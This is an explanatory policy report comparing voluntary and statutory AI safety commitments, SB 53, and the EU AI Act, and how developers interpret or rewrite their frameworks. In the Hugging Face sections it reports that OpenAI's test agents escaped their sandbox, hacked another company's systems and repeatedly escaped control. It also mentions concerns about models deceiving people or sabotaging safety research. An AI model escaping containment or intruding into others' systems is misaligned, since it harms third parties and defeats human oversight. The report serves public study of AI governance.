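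The White House said in August that its framework for testing AI models was complete but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies discussed it at a closed White House meeting on 4 August. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the programme leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download.

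Critics argue that companies cannot safely refuse to take part. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites events soon after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July the administration reportedly gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that this was a "soft compliance" system, in which a company could not really refuse once the White House saw a national security risk in its model.

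Both accounts can be partly right, because the framework and the export controls are separate instruments. The order does not require developers to submit a model, but export controls do bind companies. OpenAI's conduct shows that it went along with a request, but it is only a plausible inference that it did so because of what had happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects more strongly to the secrecy. Outsiders cannot tell what a developer has agreed to under the federal framework, or what would count as a breach.

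### The instruments compared

The table answers the five questions for each instrument as of December 2026.

| Instrument | On record? | In effect? | Legal force | Who may change it | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Yes | Uncertain; companies meant them to last until regulation | None of its own | Each company | Criticism |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes | Uncertain; historical | None of its own | Each company | Criticism |
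| White House accord, September 2026 | Yes | Yes; first deadlines on 31 December | None of its own | The signatories | No announced penalty |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | None of its own | The signatories | Criticism |
| Federal testing framework, 2026 | Written but secret | Complete in August; use undisclosed | Officially voluntary; export controls bind separately | The administration, in talks with companies | Undisclosed |
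| SB 53 framework | Yes, with redactions | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | California statute | The developer, if it publishes the change and its reasons | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Accounts of the start date differ | State statute | Legislature for the duties; developer for its framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois law | Yes | Enacted by July 2026 | State statute, with audits | Legislature for the duties; presumably developer for its framework | A violation of state law |
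| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes; frameworks go to the AI Office | Yes | EU regulation; the Code is voluntary | EU lawmakers for the Act; developer for its framework | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### One promise in four places

Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that could give expert help with biological weapons unless a filter blocks such requests, then releases one with the filter switched off.

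A developer that made a safety promise only in a blog post could delete the post the day before releasing a model that breaks the promise, and no AI law would require it to keep the promise. Leaving the post online would be riskier because SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk from its frontier models, including statements in blog posts. The attorney general could seek a penalty for the misleading statement, but not for the release itself.

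If the promise were part of a joint pledge, the developer would find it harder to remove quietly because other companies and governments would have signed the same text. An outside auditor of the kind the September accord requires might notice the missing filter and tell the board. The developer would be embarrassed and might lose customers, but the pledge itself would impose no penalty.

If a developer's framework promised a filter and its model was above the computing threshold, releasing the model with the filter off would violate SB 53, even if the developer disclosed that the filter was off. The developer could have avoided the violation by rewriting the framework before the release.

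If a statute required the filter, the developer could not remove the requirement by editing its own framework. Only the legislature, or a regulator it has authorized, could relax it. SB 53 does not require a filter, so a developer that never promised one in its framework could release the same model without it and still comply.

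## What happens when a developer breaks or rewrites a commitment

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI decides whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI was "confident" it had complied with the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

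### Who decides what a promise means

The framework calls for safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but called its wording "ambiguous". In a safety report released with the model, the company wrote that it needed the safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked that ability.

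Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous. He suggested that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Even if OpenAI's reading was right, the company still had to judge whether the model was autonomous. It relied on indirect tests and the opinion of its internal Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a good reason to want someone outside the company to check, though a benchmark lead does not prove that a model can work alone for long periods.

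A court could settle both questions, but only if the California attorney general sued. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, still described the violation as something "some have claimed". OpenAI had released the model based on its own reading of the framework, and no official had publicly contradicted that reading.

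Nuclear licensees also interpret their own commitments, but the NRC can clear up an ambiguity before it approves a request. California does not approve frameworks or releases, so nobody has to ask what a phrase means until something has gone wrong. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks. A judge asked to impose a penalty might instead read an unclear phrase in the developer's favor.

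### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly, but SB 53 apparently did not require it to report the incident to the state. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state also said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold.

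The exclusion is narrower than KQED's account suggests. It applies to only one category of critical safety incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Act excludes this behaviour when it occurs during an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, so the attorney general could have argued that the exclusion did not apply. The state would still have needed evidence of deception and of the higher risk.

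In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes this as the first such request from a major AI lab. Calvin welcomed the specific request but found it "a little funny" that OpenAI spoke of supporting SB 53, since the company backed the bill only after the governor signed it.

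### Consumer law as a substitute

Without a clear violation of SB 53, officials turned to older laws. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. The letter listed 11 categories of material for OpenAI to preserve and warned of court sanctions if it failed to do so and litigation followed (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The attorneys general also asked the company to stop evaluations that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show it had them under control. They had no court order, so OpenAI could legally have refused that request.

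California went further and opened a formal investigation in August, then served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November it sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

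California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major lab had identified, and that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

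For the deception claim, California has to show that OpenAI misled people about the oversight it had, but does not have to find a law that required constant oversight. This route can be slow. The state sued four months after the intrusion and complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. NRC inspectors, by contrast, can look for broken promises before an accident happens.

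Consumer law also lets more people sue. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but four advocacy groups brought their own consumer law case in November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which partly answers OpenAI's objection about being singled out.

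Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, before the Hugging Face incident, over alleged harm to ChatGPT users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) includes claims of deceptive practices and public nuisance. It quotes OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission", which a court may find too vague to be true or false. It also cites assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, which a court could compare with what the product did and what OpenAI knew.

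### The restructuring memorandum

California also had a signed agreement with OpenAI. In October 2025 the company was reorganising its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. Bonta, who supervises charitable assets in the state, agreed not to object to the change. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that he was "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI had told him.

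NRC staff may not base an approval on a promise that the licensee can later drop. Bonta relied on OpenAI's promises, but they are part of an agreement that neither side can end without the other's written consent. The agreement lets a safety committee of the nonprofit's board halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. It also requires directors of the for-profit company to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions.

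Under the memorandum, the nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority, but no number of days is set. These terms do not expressly give the attorney general a veto. Disputes go to San Francisco Superior Court, and the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach.

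Some of the promises are easy to check. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least one director besides the committee's chair would sit only on the nonprofit's board. After ten months it had not named one, according to Not For Private Gain. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether directors had considered only the mission when OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, three days after agents had crashed an internal server. The committee does use its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested a delay twice. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, or that anyone had told it about the earlier escapes.

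The memorandum appears to have been background to the state's investigation rather than its legal basis. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) summarises a Politico report, which noted that Bonta had signed the memorandum. Bonta himself spoke of compliance with consumer-protection, antitrust, data-security, privacy and civil rights law.

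### Promises that nobody enforces

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored the 16 signatories of the eight White House commitments of 2023, which carried no penalty for breaking them. The study divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using words from the original text. A company scored one point for each indicator if the evidence it had itself made public by the end of 2024 was sufficient, and zero otherwise.

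The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024, up to a year after the others. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so they may understate what companies did. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some of the 11 companies also developed few models themselves. The study found that, more than a year after most of the companies had signed, an outsider could not confirm nearly half of what they had promised. It had no comparison group of companies under enforceable rules, so it cannot show that penalties would have raised the scores. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would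 count as fulfilment, and suggest that companies report their progress after six months.

### Rewriting a framework

A developer can avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first. Under SB 53, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. It does not need anyone's approval, and the justification does not have to show that the new version is as safe as the old one. A developer could apparently weaken its framework and release a model before publishing the change or justifying it.

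Under the NRC's 50.59 test, the licensee also judges its own change first. But if the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents, the licensee must get approval before making it.

OpenAI's frameworks show how much this difference can matter. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework, written specifically to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It also kept its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI, compared the two and called the new one "watered-down", citing the sections it relied on.

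| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches "critical" capability | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside experts | Third parties help run evaluations and stress-test safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges the risks | The Safety Advisory Group | Group not given this responsibility |
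| Models used inside the company | Covered | Mostly limited to models released externally |

OpenAI can be penalised under SB 53 for failing to follow the Frontier Governance Framework. If that is now its only framework under the Act, the stricter promises in the older document have become voluntary. That would be the reverse of escalation, and OpenAI would have done it without withdrawing any of those promises. The limit to externally released models matters especially because the Hugging Face incident happened during internal testing. A lawyer for the state could reply that SB 53 requires a framework to address the risks of internal use, and that OpenAI cannot reduce its legal duties by choosing which document to call its framework.

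OpenAI may have had an ordinary reason for writing a second document. A company that can be penalized for any sentence in a document has an incentive to include only what the law requires, and without a second document OpenAI might have deleted its stricter promises altogether. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED.

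The Preparedness Framework set out no safeguards for models with critical capabilities, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. On 18 August the company announced that it would update the framework and adopt new safeguards, citing the Hugging Face incident and a preliminary finding that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It also slowed some training. Not For Private Gain reported that by September OpenAI had classified Astra as critical but had not yet updated the framework.

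A regulator that had to approve changes in advance could have asked for the missing safeguards much earlier, but it could also have delayed the stricter rules OpenAI wanted in August. The NRC found in the 1990s that licensees sometimes kept ineffective commitments because changing them took too much effort. California could require approval only for changes that weaken a framework, but someone would have to decide which changes those are. OpenAI could argue that a new monitoring system makes an old restriction unnecessary, and a regulator would need technical staff to check that claim.

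### Should the state write the standards?

California is considering whether to take some of these decisions away from developers. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, one setting up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors. In *Executive Order N-9-26*, dated 18 September, he asked officials to study further steps, including placing independent assessors inside the labs, having outsiders verify safety frameworks, and widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover loss of control.

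The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state "should set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow". Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

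This would escalate commitments further than SB 53, which requires developers to keep promises whose content they choose. Under the proposal, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would have been about the state's wording instead of OpenAI's. But these are recommendations, and the legislature would have to pass most of them into law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill that would have required safety tests before some releases.

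The main argument for waiting is that the state might choose the wrong standards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that AI changes so quickly that premature rules risk "entrenching ineffective policies". For example, the computing threshold that the legislature set in SB 53 in 2025 may already have missed some of the most capable models by the end of 2026.

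The Carnegie report also acknowledges that delay can expose society to serious risks. It defends SB 53 as a way out of the dilemma. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, government checks their claims, and later laws can build on the results. The report predicts that California will need stronger assessment and better incident reporting. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, though this does not affect the merits of the argument.

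The Hugging Face incident weakens the case for waiting under the present law, because SB 53 cannot supply evidence for better rules if developers do not have to report such incidents. A wider reporting duty would be unlikely to entrench a bad safety method, because it would not prescribe any method. Standards for containing models during tests would prescribe more, but recent failures offer some evidence of what they should cover. Of the three, a cap on recursive self-improvement is the hardest to support with evidence, because officials would have to set a limit before seeing the process they feared. If waiting for that evidence could be catastrophic, however, the cap is also the easiest to justify.

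The risk of entrenchment also depends on who could revise the standards. If the legislature wrote them into a statute, it would have to pass another law to correct a mistake. An agency could correct mistakes faster, but it could also relax the standards with less public debate.
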